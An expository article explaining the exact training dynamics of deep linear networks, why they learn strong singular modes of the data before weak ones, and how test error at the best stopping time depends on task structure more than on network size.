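# Why deep linear networks learn the strongest structure in data first, and why their test error depends more on the task than on network size

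## What a deep linear network is and what is to be predicted

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training chooses the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A trained network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also performs well on inputs outside the training examples.

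A deep linear network is a neural network with the nonlinear steps removed, leaving only the weight matrices. It is a poor tool for practical work, but it is useful to study because, under suitable conditions, researchers can solve its training exactly. The solution gives the order in which the network learns the patterns in its data and the error it will make on new inputs. That error has proved hard to explain in ordinary networks.

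### The generalisation puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image-recognition networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained the same networks on a copy in which every label was random. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though there was nothing to learn from them. The results below are for networks without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

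| Network | Weights | Training / test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training / test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |

CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so each network had around 30 weights per image. Guessing scores 10 per cent.

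Statistical learning theory, the classical account of generalisation, bounds the difference between test and training error using the network's capacity, which is roughly the number of different labellings it can fit. For Inception, the difference was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the network and the images must therefore be at least 90 points, so it can't explain why the difference is only 14 with true labels. Size also doesn't explain the differences between networks. Inception and the plain network are within about 5 per cent of each other in size and both fit the training set perfectly, but their test accuracies on true labels differ by 33 points.

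*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that worst-case capacity bounds for neural networks grow at least as fast as the number of weights, and Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, call such bounds vacuous at practical scale. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that the standard capacity measures fail here but sees little mystery, pointing to older bounds that depend on how compressible the trained network is rather than on everything it could have fitted.

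These bounds are informative. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, consider a typical language model with a training loss of about 2 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, and a token is a word or piece of one). Their bound allows the test loss to be about 1.8 nats higher, while blind guessing would give a loss of about 11. The bound is still loose, because the actual difference tends to be very small. A bound based on compressed size also does not explain why gradient descent finds a compressible network.

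Many recent accounts hold that training prefers simple solutions among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a related objection to these accounts in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They argue that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual solution with low error on new data, so calling a solution simple does not explain why its error is low. A solvable model can supply this connection for one kind of task, but it requires an explicit assumption about what the true pattern looks like.

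### A linear map with nonlinear training

A deep linear network multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by L weight matrices in a row, with L at least 2:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

The numbers passed from one matrix to the next form a hidden layer, and the hidden width is the count of numbers in that layer. Some papers count layers of units, including the input and output, so *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) calls the network with two matrices a "three layer network".

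A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so a deep linear network can represent only the functions that ordinary linear regression can, however many layers it has. As a result, Saxe and colleagues write, such a network "will underfit and perform poorly on complex real world problems".

Depth changes how the network trains. Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, with weights a and b, so that it computes abx, and the correct output is x. The squared error is then proportional to (1 − ab)². This factor is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but it is 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0. A bowl-shaped surface cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so this error surface is not bowl-shaped. With a single weight w in place of ab, the error would be proportional to (1 − w)², which is bowl-shaped.

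The slope of the error with respect to a is proportional to b, and the slope with respect to b is proportional to a, so both slopes are zero at the midpoint, a = b = 0, even though the error there is far from its minimum. A point where the gradient is zero but the error can still fall in some direction is called a saddle. Here, the error falls when both weights increase together. Training slows down near the saddle, which is why small starting weights matter so much in what follows.

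*Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) separates three questions about deep learning: what a network can represent, whether gradient descent can train it, and whether the result generalises. Linear networks are trivial only in what they can represent. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys them for much the same reason, because their training has many features of real deep learning and can still be analysed exactly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics, which are simple enough to solve and rich enough to suggest what to look for elsewhere.

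### What the network sees of its data

Each training example pairs an input x with a desired output y. Gradient descent lowers the squared error, the sum over examples of ‖y − W₂W₁x‖². Expanding the square shows that the examples affect training only through two matrices. One is the input correlation matrix, the sum over examples of xxᵀ. The other is the input-output correlation matrix C, the sum over examples of yxᵀ, which measures how strongly each output is associated with each input.

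The theory starts from white inputs, meaning inputs whose directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The input correlation matrix is then the identity, and C carries everything about the data that matters for training. With small steps, gradient descent follows the equations

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where t counts passes through the data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The bracket is the part of C that the network has yet to reproduce. Each matrix changes in proportion to this remainder multiplied by the *other* matrix, which is the same coupling as between a and b above.

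The singular value decomposition turns C into separate pieces. It writes any matrix as a sum of modes, each consisting of an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s, the singular value:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The directions have length 1, and the input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions.

For example, suppose the data consist of two pairs: the input (1, 0) with the output (1, 3), and the input (0, 1) with the output (3, 1). The inputs are white, and C has the rows (1, 3) and (3, 1). C maps (1, 1) to (4, 4), which is four times the input, and (1, −1) to (−2, 2), which is twice as long as the input and points the opposite way. So C has one mode of strength 4, for what the two input coordinates have in common, and one of strength 2, for the difference between them.

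Hidden width limits how many modes a network can hold. With a single hidden unit, this network can at best keep the mode of strength 4 and drop the mode of strength 2. The product of its matrices then has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and a squared error of 2² = 4 remains however long the network trains.

### Teacher, student and two meanings of error

To predict performance on new data, one has to know what process generated the data. Physicists who study learning have therefore long used a setup in which a known model, the teacher, generates the examples and a second model, the student, trains on them. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reviews this method.

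Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, apply it to deep linear networks. Their teacher is a matrix W̄ with only a few modes, and their student is a deep linear network that may have many more hidden units than it needs to match the teacher. The training outputs are y = W̄x + z, with random noise z. In the basic case, there are as many training examples as input dimensions, and the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The correlation matrix C is then W̄ plus a noise matrix, and the student has to learn W̄ from C alone.

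Each mode therefore has a strength s̄ in the teacher, ŝ in the noisy training data and s in the student. Lampinen and Ganguli scale the noise so that its singular values are of the same order as the teacher's. They fix the noise strength at 1, so the teacher strength s̄ is also a signal-to-noise ratio.

In this set-up, training and test error are both distances between matrices. Training error is the sum of squared entries of W − C, where W is the product of the student's matrices, divided by the same sum for C. Test error is the sum of squared entries of W − W̄, divided by the same sum for W̄. Test error compares the student's outputs with the teacher's noise-free outputs.

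In the earlier two-by-two case, the teacher could be the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1), and noise could turn it into training data with rows (1.5, 3) and (3, 0.5). The strengths in the data are then about 4.04 and 2.04 instead of 4 and 2, and the directions are slightly tilted. Before training, a student with weights near zero has a training error and a test error of about 1. After full training, it matches the noisy data exactly, so its training error is 0 and its test error is 0.5/20, or 0.025.

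Over the same period, the *gap* between test and training error grew from 0 to 0.025. By that measure the student got worse, although its predictions went from uninformative to nearly right. Papers use "generalization error" loosely. Zhang and colleagues use it for the gap, as does the introduction of Lampinen and Ganguli's paper, but that paper's main result concerns test error itself.

### The claim

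Lampinen and Ganguli's result is about early stopping, which means ending training when test error is lowest. In the abstract, they write that the error at that point "primarily depends on task structure and is independent of network size". In the discussion, they make the weaker claim that it depends on task structure "much more than network size". In the introduction, they limit the result to networks that start from small weights and are expressive enough to reach a small training error.

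The claim to test is that *test error at the best stopping time depends mainly on the structure of the task, provided that the network can fit the task and starts from small weights.* Task structure means the number of teacher modes, their strengths relative to the noise, and the aspect ratio A, which is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. Network size means width and depth. Test error is not fully independent of size, because a network too narrow for its task will do worse. The claim does not cover networks trained to the very end, or how long training takes.

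The proposed reason is that the network learns strong modes before weak ones, and most noise is weak. Simon and colleagues still describe the benefit of this ordering for generalisation as something researchers have "hypothesized". For the linear model one can calculate it, in five steps:

1. Find the modes of the training data.
2. Work out when the network learns each of them.
3. Allow for what noise has done to their strengths and directions.
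4. Combine these into the test error at every moment, and locate its lowest point.
5. Change the assumptions one at a time and see whether the prediction survives.

A single example serves for all of them. Its dimensions and teacher strengths come from Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 |
| Outputs | 50 (so A = 0.5) |
| Training examples | 100 |
| Hidden width of the student | 50, with two weight matrices |
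| Teacher strengths s̄ | 6, 4 and 2 |
| Noise strength | 1 |
| Starting strength ε of every student mode | 0.001 |

This student has 7,500 weights and 100 examples, and with 50 hidden units it can fit any outputs on those examples, including random ones. It therefore presents the same puzzle as the image networks on a smaller scale. The squared strengths of the teacher's three modes add up to 56, while those of the noise add up to about 50 but are spread over 50 modes.

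## Find the data's modes and the time each takes to learn

The coupling between W₁ and W₂ makes the training equations hard to solve. Saxe and colleagues solved them in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* by writing both matrices in terms of the modes of C. With suitable initial weights, the equations then separate into one small problem per mode.

### Separating the modes

Write C as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and S has the strengths ŝ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then write W₁ = M₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UM₂. Each column of M₁ holds the weights that lead from one input direction into the hidden units, and each row of M₂ holds the weights that lead from the hidden units to one output direction. Because the directions within U and within V are at right angles and have length 1, they cancel out of the training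 equations:

τ dM₁/dt = M₂ᵀ(S − M₂M₁)

τ dM₂/dt = (S − M₂M₁)M₁ᵀ

These have the same form as before, except that the diagonal matrix S has replaced C. Now take mode i, and let aᵢ be its column of M₁ and bᵢ its row of M₂. Both are lists of numbers with one entry per hidden unit, and aᵢ changes as follows:

τ daᵢ/dt = (ŝᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ

The sum runs over all the other modes j, and the equation for bᵢ is the same with a and b exchanged. The product aᵢ·bᵢ is the strength that the student currently gives to mode i. While it is below ŝᵢ, the term in brackets makes aᵢ grow in the direction of bᵢ, and bᵢ in the direction of aᵢ. If aᵢ·bⱼ is not zero, there is crosstalk, meaning that part of the input for mode i ends up in the output for mode j. C contains no such connection, so the sum makes training remove it.

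Saxe and colleagues choose initial weights that prevent crosstalk between modes. Within the hidden layer, the incoming and outgoing weights of each mode point in the same direction, at right angles to those of every other mode. The products aᵢ·bⱼ between different modes are then zero and stay zero, so each mode develops independently of the others.

Setting up this start requires already knowing the directions in C, so its purpose is to make the equations solvable. But in the *Supplementary Information* to their later work on how children learn categories, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli note that small random weights give nearly the same curves because crosstalk decays during training.

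### Two weights that drive each other

Each mode now needs only two numbers, the length a of its incoming weights and the length b of its outgoing weights. The student's strength for the mode is s = ab, and the equations become

τ da/dt = b(ŝ − ab)

τ db/dt = a(ŝ − ab)

This is the network with one hidden unit from the previous section, with ŝ in place of 1 as the correct value of ab.

Multiplying the equation for a by a, and the equation for b by b, makes their right-hand sides identical, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and a² − b² never changes. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in which doubling a and halving b leaves the network's output, and therefore its error, unchanged.

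Because a² − b² stays constant, the two layers become nearly equal as they grow from small starting weights. If a starts at 0.04 and b at 0.025, their product is 0.001 and a² − b² is 0.000975. For a mode of strength 4.19 in the data, a and b both end near 2.05 and differ by only about 0.0002. Assuming that a and b are equal from the beginning therefore introduces little error. Saxe and colleagues also solve the unequal case, and for small starting weights they again find a learning time proportional to 1/ŝ.

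By the product rule, ab changes at the rate (a² + b²)(ŝ − ab)/τ. With a = b, both squares equal s, which gives a single equation for the strength of the mode:

τ ds/dt = 2s(ŝ − s)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use to describe a population growing towards the limit of its food supply. Growth is slow at first because the factor s is small, and slows again at the end because the factor ŝ − s shrinks as less remains to be learned.

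The easiest way to solve it is to follow the ratio of what the student has learned of the mode to what is still missing, s/(ŝ − s). Differentiating the logarithm of this ratio gives exactly 2ŝ/τ, so the ratio grows exponentially at a constant rate throughout training. It starts at ε/(ŝ − ε), and rearranging gives the learning curve:

s(t) = ŝ / (1 + (ŝ/ε − 1)e^(−2ŝt/τ))

The curve is S-shaped. It stays close to ε for a while, rises steeply, and then levels off at ŝ. It reaches half of ŝ when the ratio equals 1, which happens at

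t/τ = ln(ŝ/ε − 1) / (2ŝ)

This is the mode's rise time. Strong modes rise earlier because ŝ is in the denominator. The logarithm delays them slightly, since a strong mode has to grow further from the same start, but it varies too little to change the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a paper on optimisers, restates the 1/ŝ rule as a standard result.

The steep part of the curve is brief. *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) uses a straight-line approximation to estimate that it lasts 2τ/ŝ. This duration does not depend on ε, but the wait before it grows as ε shrinks. From a small enough start, a mode therefore spends nearly all of its learning time on the plateau around the saddle at a = b = 0, with almost no visible progress.

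### Why one matrix gives no order

With a single weight matrix W and white inputs, the training equation is τ dW/dt = C − W. Each mode follows τ ds/dt = ŝ − s, and from a start at zero its strength is

s(t) = ŝ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

The fraction in brackets is the same for every mode, so all of them reach half their final strength at t/τ = ln 2, or about 0.69, whether they are strong or weak and whether they come from the teacher or from noise. A strong mode gains more strength per step only because its final strength is larger. At every moment the student is a scaled-down copy of C, with signal and noise in the same proportions as in the training data, so stopping early changes only the scale of the copy.

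With one matrix, each weight moves at a speed set only by its distance from the target, but with two, that error is multiplied by the other weight, so an increase in either a or b speeds up the other. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this dynamical feedback and describe its effect as "rich-get-richer". While s is small, it grows like e^(2ŝt/τ), so a mode that is twice as strong has twice the growth rate, and the difference compounds. At t/τ = 0.5, a mode of strength 6 has grown by a factor of about 400 and its weights are already large, whereas a mode of strength 3 has grown by a factor of about 20.

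Saxe and colleagues also compare how long each kind of network takes to bring a mode within ε of its final strength. The time is about (τ/ŝ) ln(ŝ/ε) for a network with two matrices and about τ ln(ŝ/ε) for a network with one. With ε at 0.001, the two-matrix network learns a mode of strength 6.12 by t/τ = 1.42 and one of strength 1.71 by 4.36. The one-matrix network takes until 8.72 and 7.44. It learns the stronger mode last because that mode starts further from its final strength and both modes approach their final strengths at the same relative rate.

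This comparison depends on white inputs. When inputs vary more along some directions than others, a single matrix also learns those directions at different speeds, but the order depends on the input variance rather than on how strongly each direction is associated with the outputs.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) describes a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the animals share another, the plants share a third, and each item has one of its own, such as "can fly" for the canary. The strongest mode covers what all four have in common. The next separates animals from plants, and the two weakest separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. The strongest mode is 2.65 times as strong as each of the two weakest, and the second is 1.73 times as strong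 as each of them.

Consider the output "can fly" when the input is the salmon. The correct value is 0, and full strength for "yes" is 1. The complete contributions are:

- 0.25 from the mode common to all four items
- 0.25 from the mode for animals against plants
- −0.5 from the mode for canary against salmon

The three contributions add up to 0. With one matrix, they grow in proportion, so the output stays at 0 throughout training. With two matrices, the positive contributions grow before the negative one does. At the starting strength of 0.0001 that Saxe and colleagues used, the output climbs to about 0.44 and then falls back to 0. For a time, the network has learned that the salmon is an animal but not that it differs from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare this with young children's temporary false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

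### The example: three teacher modes and the strongest noise

In the running example, noise raises the teacher's strengths from 6, 4 and 2 to 6.12, 4.19 and 2.37 in the training data. Noise also creates additional modes, the strongest of which has strength 1.71. These values come from a result on random matrices that a later section explains. With ε at 0.001, the formulas above give the following times, in units of τ.

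| Mode | Strength ŝ in the data | Rise time | Length of rise | Share of ŝ at t/τ = 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 6 | 6.12 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Teacher, 4 | 4.19 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Teacher, 2 | 2.37 | 1.64 | 0.84 | 5% | 34% | 85% |
| Strongest noise | 1.71 | 2.18 | 1.17 | 2% | 9% | 35% |
| Any mode, one matrix | any | 0.69 | – | 63% | 78% | 86% |

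At a learning rate of 0.01, the strongest mode would rise after about 71 passes through the data. The formulas hold only if the learning rate is small enough that the time scale of the fastest mode, τ/ŝ, is much longer than a single pass.

All three teacher modes rise before any noise mode does. The weaker noise modes, with strengths down to about 0.29, follow the strongest one over a long stretch that ends near t/τ = 9.7. By t/τ = 1, the student with two matrices has learned 2 per cent of the strongest noise mode, while a student with a single matrix would have learned 63 per cent of every noise mode.

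However, the student starts learning the strongest noise mode before it finishes learning the weakest teacher mode, because the two have similar strengths and weak modes are learned slowly. At t/τ = 2, the student has learned 85 per cent of the teacher mode and 35 per cent of the noise mode. Stopping at any time therefore means losing some signal, accepting some noise, or both.

The order also depends on every mode having the same starting strength. If the mode of strength 2.37 started at 0.021 or more while the others started at 0.001, it would rise before the mode of strength 4.19. Wendin and Altafini give a case in which training does not follow the sequence even though the layers are balanced and the modes do not interact. They leave open whether interaction between all the modes is enough to guarantee the sequence.

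### A threshold that moves down through the strengths

We can also fix the time and read the learning curve as a function of ŝ. At any moment, the student has learned nearly all of the strong modes and almost nothing of the weak ones, with a narrow band of half-learned modes in between. As training continues, this band moves towards weaker modes. Lampinen and Ganguli call this a "singular mode detection wave".

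The middle of the band is the strength whose rise time equals the current time. In the example, this strength is about 9.1 at t/τ = 0.5, 4.2 at 1, 1.9 at 2 and 0.84 at 4. It falls by slightly more than half each time the training time doubles.

Lampinen and Ganguli write that by time t the network has learned the modes with ŝ above t/τ. This must be a slip, because that threshold rises during training, while the one in their equation falls. At t/τ = 1, the strongest noise mode would count as learned under the written rule, but by the equation it is 2 per cent learned. At t/τ = 3, the teacher mode of strength 2.37 would count as not yet learned, but by the equation it is more than 99 per cent learned.

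A proof from October 2026 confirms the direction, and it does not need a start that matches the data. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, set one matrix to zero and give the other small random weights of scale ρ, where ρ plays the part of ε. In the limit of very small ρ, the network at time t has learned the modes stronger than

ln(1/ρ) / (2t/τ)

and none of the weaker ones, provided that it has enough hidden units. This agrees with the rise-time formula once the start is so small that ln ŝ is negligible beside ln(1/ε). A start of 0.001 is not that small. At t/τ = 1, the limiting formula gives a threshold of 3.5 in the example, compared with the exact 4.2.

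When the data have only a few modes, the training error in this limit falls in steps. On each flat stretch, the network has fully learned the strongest modes, while the weights for the rest are still close to zero. Martin and colleagues confirm that the points where training stalls are saddles, so training moves from one saddle to the next, staying near each while the next mode grows. With very many modes of similar strength, the steps merge into a smooth decline. Martin and colleagues analyze how the network fits C, but not its test error.

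### The 2013 simulation

Saxe and colleagues tested the learning curve on artificial data generated from a family tree. Every branch splits in two at each of five levels, which gives 32 items at the tips. To create one feature, such as "can move", they set the root to +1 or −1 at random and passed the value down the tree, flipping its sign with probability 0.1 along each branch. They repeated this 1,000 times to give every item 1,000 features, and items with a more recent common ancestor shared more of them. Each item had its own input pattern, orthogonal to the other 31, so the inputs were white.

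In *Learning hierarchical category structure*, Saxe and colleagues show that the modes of such data match the splits in the tree, and that the modes for broad distinctions are stronger than those for fine ones. They also give a formula for the strengths. Together with the rise-time formula and the simulation's settings (learning rate 0.0005, starting strength one millionth), it gives the time each mode takes to learn.

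| What the modes capture | Number of modes | Strength | Passes to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 1 | 81.0 | 225 |
| 16 items against 16 | 1 | 56.0 | 319 |
| 8 against 8 | 2 | 46.5 | 379 |
| 4 against 4 | 4 | 37.6 | 464 |
| 2 against 2 | 8 | 28.6 | 599 |
| 1 against 1 | 16 | 19.0 | 883 |

The strengths are exact only for an unlimited number of features. With 1,000 features, modes on the same row differ a little.

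Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units on these data from small random weights, and plotted seven of its modes against the predicted curves. They did the same with a network whose hidden units apply tanh, a function that is nearly linear around zero and flattens out for large values. To compare the tanh network with the theory, they calculated the correlation matrix between the inputs and the network's own outputs, and measured how much of each data mode the matrix contained.

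Saxe and colleagues describe the predicted curves as a reasonable approximation for both networks. They also measured the difference between the actual and predicted half-way times over 100 random starts. They attribute the delays to crosstalk between modes at a random start and the flattening of tanh, which the formula leaves out. In a separate run in *Learning hierarchical category structure*, ten linear networks trained from different random starts on a smaller tree, with 10,000 features and only three distinct strengths, all stayed close to the theory.

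This is good evidence that the special start does not create the order of learning in linear networks. The tanh result is weaker evidence about nonlinear networks in general, because small weights keep tanh in its nearly linear range early in training and the features came from a process whose structure a linear map can capture. Saxe and colleagues expected the agreement to depend on the problem.

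In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) later applied the same pair of equations for a and b to tasks that no linear map of the inputs can solve. They trained a nonlinear network with two layers of weights on five parity tasks, in which the network must report whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. Some tasks appeared in the data more often than others, and each task's frequency set its growth rate in the equations. They fitted one constant to a network trained on a single task, and the equations then predicted the order in which the network learned all five tasks and roughly when it learned each one.

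## Allow for depth and for the size of the starting weights

The rise-time formula in the previous section applies to two weight matrices that both start small. Each mode takes longer to rise when there are more matrices, and the order of learning can disappear when the starting weights are large.

### The equation for L matrices

Suppose that every matrix passes each mode on to the next matrix without mixing it with the others. A mode then needs one number per matrix, a₁ to a_L, and its strength in the student is the product s = a₁a₂⋯a_L. Gradient descent changes each number as follows:

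τ daₖ/dt = (s/aₖ)(ŝ − s)

Here s/aₖ is the product of all the other numbers. As with two matrices, the differences between the squares of these numbers never change, so numbers that start equal stay equal. Each of them is then s^(1/L), and Saxe and colleagues obtain a single equation for the strength of the mode:

τ ds/dt = L · s^(2−2/L) · (ŝ − s)

The factor ŝ − s is the part of the mode the network has not yet learned, so growth stops when s reaches ŝ. The factor L appears because all L matrices change at once and each change adds to the product. The factor s^(2−2/L) is the square of s^(1−1/L), which is the product of the other L − 1 numbers. This product is squared because it scales both the step in each matrix and the effect of that step on the output.

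For L = 1 the middle factor is 1, which leaves the equation for a single matrix, and L = 2 gives the logistic equation. For L = 4, Lampinen and Ganguli give a formula for the time at which a mode reaches a given strength, but they have to invert it numerically to get the learning curve.

### How long the first plateau lasts

While s is small, the last factor is close to ŝ and the middle factor controls the growth. With two matrices the middle factor is s itself, so growth is exponential, and every tenfold cut in the starting strength ε adds the same amount to the wait. With three or more matrices the power of s is greater than 1, so growth is far slower at first and then accelerates sharply. The wait is approximately

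t/τ = ε^(−(L−2)/L) / ((L−2)ŝ)

The table gives rise times for the running example, from the exact solutions.

| Matrices | Teacher, 6 | Teacher, 4 | Teacher, 2 | Strongest noise | Teacher, 6, with ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.18 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 2.26 | 3.95 | 5.44 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 3.74 | 6.59 | 9.14 | 81.6 |

Making the starting strength ε a thousand times smaller less than doubles the wait with two matrices, but makes it about 32 times as long with four. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) and *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) find the same laws for random starting weights. Both papers use the size α of the individual weights instead of ε, so the wait grows as log(1/α) for two matrices and as α^(−(L−2))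 for more than two. These laws match the ones in ε because ε is a product of L such weights.

Deeper networks still learn stronger modes first, because the wait before a mode is learned is still proportional to 1/ŝ, and depth separates the modes more cleanly. When the weakest teacher mode reaches 85 per cent of its strength in the data, a student with two matrices has learned 35 per cent of the strongest noise mode, compared with 2 per cent for three matrices and less than 1 per cent for four. These figures assume that the starting weights are aligned with the data, and they do not measure the effect on test error.

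Depth can slow learning greatly or hardly at all, depending on what one holds fixed. Saxe and colleagues fix the product ε and find that learning time stays finite however deep the network is, if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L to keep training stable. They trained networks with 2 to 99 matrices on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from a starting strength of 0.001, and the learning time levelled off as depth increased. Jacot and colleagues instead fix the size of each weight, so the product shrinks with every added matrix. If each aₖ starts at 0.1, the strongest mode in the running example is not learned until about t/τ = 8 with four matrices and about 400 with six.

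As one remedy, Saxe and colleagues propose starting every matrix as a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1. The product then also has singular values of 1 at any depth, and learning times on MNIST stopped growing with depth. But a starting strength of 1 is large enough that, in the running example, the strongest noise mode would begin training at 59 per cent of its final strength and the weakest teacher mode at 42 per cent.

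### Plateaus as passages near saddles

The flat stretches in the training error come from the shape of the error surface. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global for a linear network with two weight matrices, so training cannot get trapped in a poor minimum. The other points where the gradient vanishes are saddles. In Saxe and colleagues' account, the network at each saddle represents some of the data's modes at full strength and the rest at zero.

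The two-by-two example from the first section, with modes of strength 4 and 2 and a single hidden unit, shows why such points are unstable. The gradient is zero when the unit represents only the weaker mode, and the squared error there is 4² = 16. Turning the unit's incoming and outgoing weights slightly towards the stronger mode lowers the error, so the point is a saddle. A network with spare hidden units escapes by growing a missing mode from zero.

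When the starting weights are small, training passes near one saddle for each number of modes learned. In the running example, the training error is about 1 at the saddle with no modes and 0.65, 0.49 and 0.44 at those with one, two and three teacher modes. The noise modes account for the remaining 0.44. With two matrices and ε = 0.001, the modes' rises overlap, so the later plateaus are barely visible. With four matrices, the first mode rises within about 0.09 units of time and the next follows 1.2 units later, leaving a clear plateau between them.

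*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) proves that the rank of the solution, meaning the number of modes in the product of the matrices, rises one step at a time. Each mode starts at e^(−δ) in both matrices, time is measured in units of δ, and δ grows without limit. Each learning curve then becomes a step at time 1/ŝ. Between the k-th step and the next, the network is exactly the best fit to the data among matrices with k modes. In the running example, the teacher modes would step up at 0.16, 0.24 and 0.42, and the first noise mode at 0.59. The proof also covers gradient descent with a finite step size, as long as the step size is small compared with the gaps between neighbouring strengths. It requires two matrices and a start aligned with the data.

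For random starting weights and any depth, Jacot and colleagues proved only the first passage between saddles. As the starting weights shrink, training leaves the saddle at zero along a path on which every matrix has rank 1, and it approaches a saddle of rank 1. This happens with certainty for two or three matrices and with a probability of at least one half for more. They conjecture that the later passages follow the same pattern, but training might reach the second saddle from an unlucky direction, which the random start rules out at the first. The 2026 proof by Martin and colleagues covers the whole sequence for two matrices when one of them starts at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) predicts every saddle and the time of every jump for networks with only diagonal matrices.

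Simulations support the conjecture for deeper networks. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained a network with six matrices on a teacher with five modes. The network learned the modes in descending order of strength, and the sharp drops in training error coincided with increases in the number of singular values clearly above zero.

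### Aligned and random starts

A student with random weights has to find the data's directions before it can follow the exact learning curves. With two matrices and small weights, it does so quickly. As long as little of a mode has been learned, the equations for its incoming weights a and outgoing weights b reduce to

τ da/dt = ŝb and τ db/dt = ŝa

The sum a + b therefore grows as e^(ŝt/τ), while the difference a − b shrinks as e^(−ŝt/τ), so any mismatch between incoming and outgoing weights fades while both are still tiny. For the strongest mode in the running example, the ratio of the sum to the difference has grown by a factor of more than 100 by t/τ = 0.4, well before the mode rises at 0.71.

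Crosstalk between modes takes longer to disappear. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) solves the case of two inputs and two outputs exactly when the two weight matrices start balanced (W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂). The crosstalk can grow at first. For two modes of equal strength, it peaks when they are roughly half learned, then falls to zero. From a small random start, it stays close to zero throughout, so the aligned solution is a reasonable approximation.

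Lampinen and Ganguli compared aligned and random students on tasks with the dimensions of the running example. With one hidden layer, the random student lagged only slightly behind the aligned one, mostly late in training. With three hidden layers, the lag was much longer, and a mode's directions did not fully align until about the time its strength rose. Stronger modes aligned sooner at both depths. The lag delayed the best stopping time but left the lowest test error almost unchanged.

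The growth equations suggest that depth slows alignment by delaying the weights' early growth. A matrix's directions can't turn much until its weights have changed by an amount comparable to their starting size. With two matrices, the weights for the strongest mode double within the first sixth of the wait before the rise. With four, each matrix's weight for that mode grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, which are all small at first, so doubling takes three quarters of the wait.

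### What large starting weights do

In a network with two matrices, ignoring crosstalk, a mode grows at a rate proportional to |a|² + |b|² times the gap between its current and final strength. If the weights start small, this sum grows along with the mode, so the network learns strong modes first. If the weights start large, the sum is already large and hardly changes. Every mode then approaches its final strength at the same relative rate, as in a network with one matrix. This is the lazy regime, in which training barely changes the hidden features. Training from small weights is the rich regime.

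Large weights need not produce large outputs. In a wide hidden layer, two random lists of weights are nearly at right angles, so a·b can be small even when a and b are both long. How small individual weights must be therefore depends on the hidden width w. If each weight has variance w^(−γ), then |a|² is about w^(1−γ), which grows with width when γ is below 1 and shrinks when γ is above 1. Jacot and colleagues prove that the error surface around the start also changes at γ = 1. As width grows, a start with γ below 1 lies very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, while a start with γ above 1 lies close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. Wendin and Altafini point out that width alone does not make a network lazy, because one can choose the starting weights to compensate.

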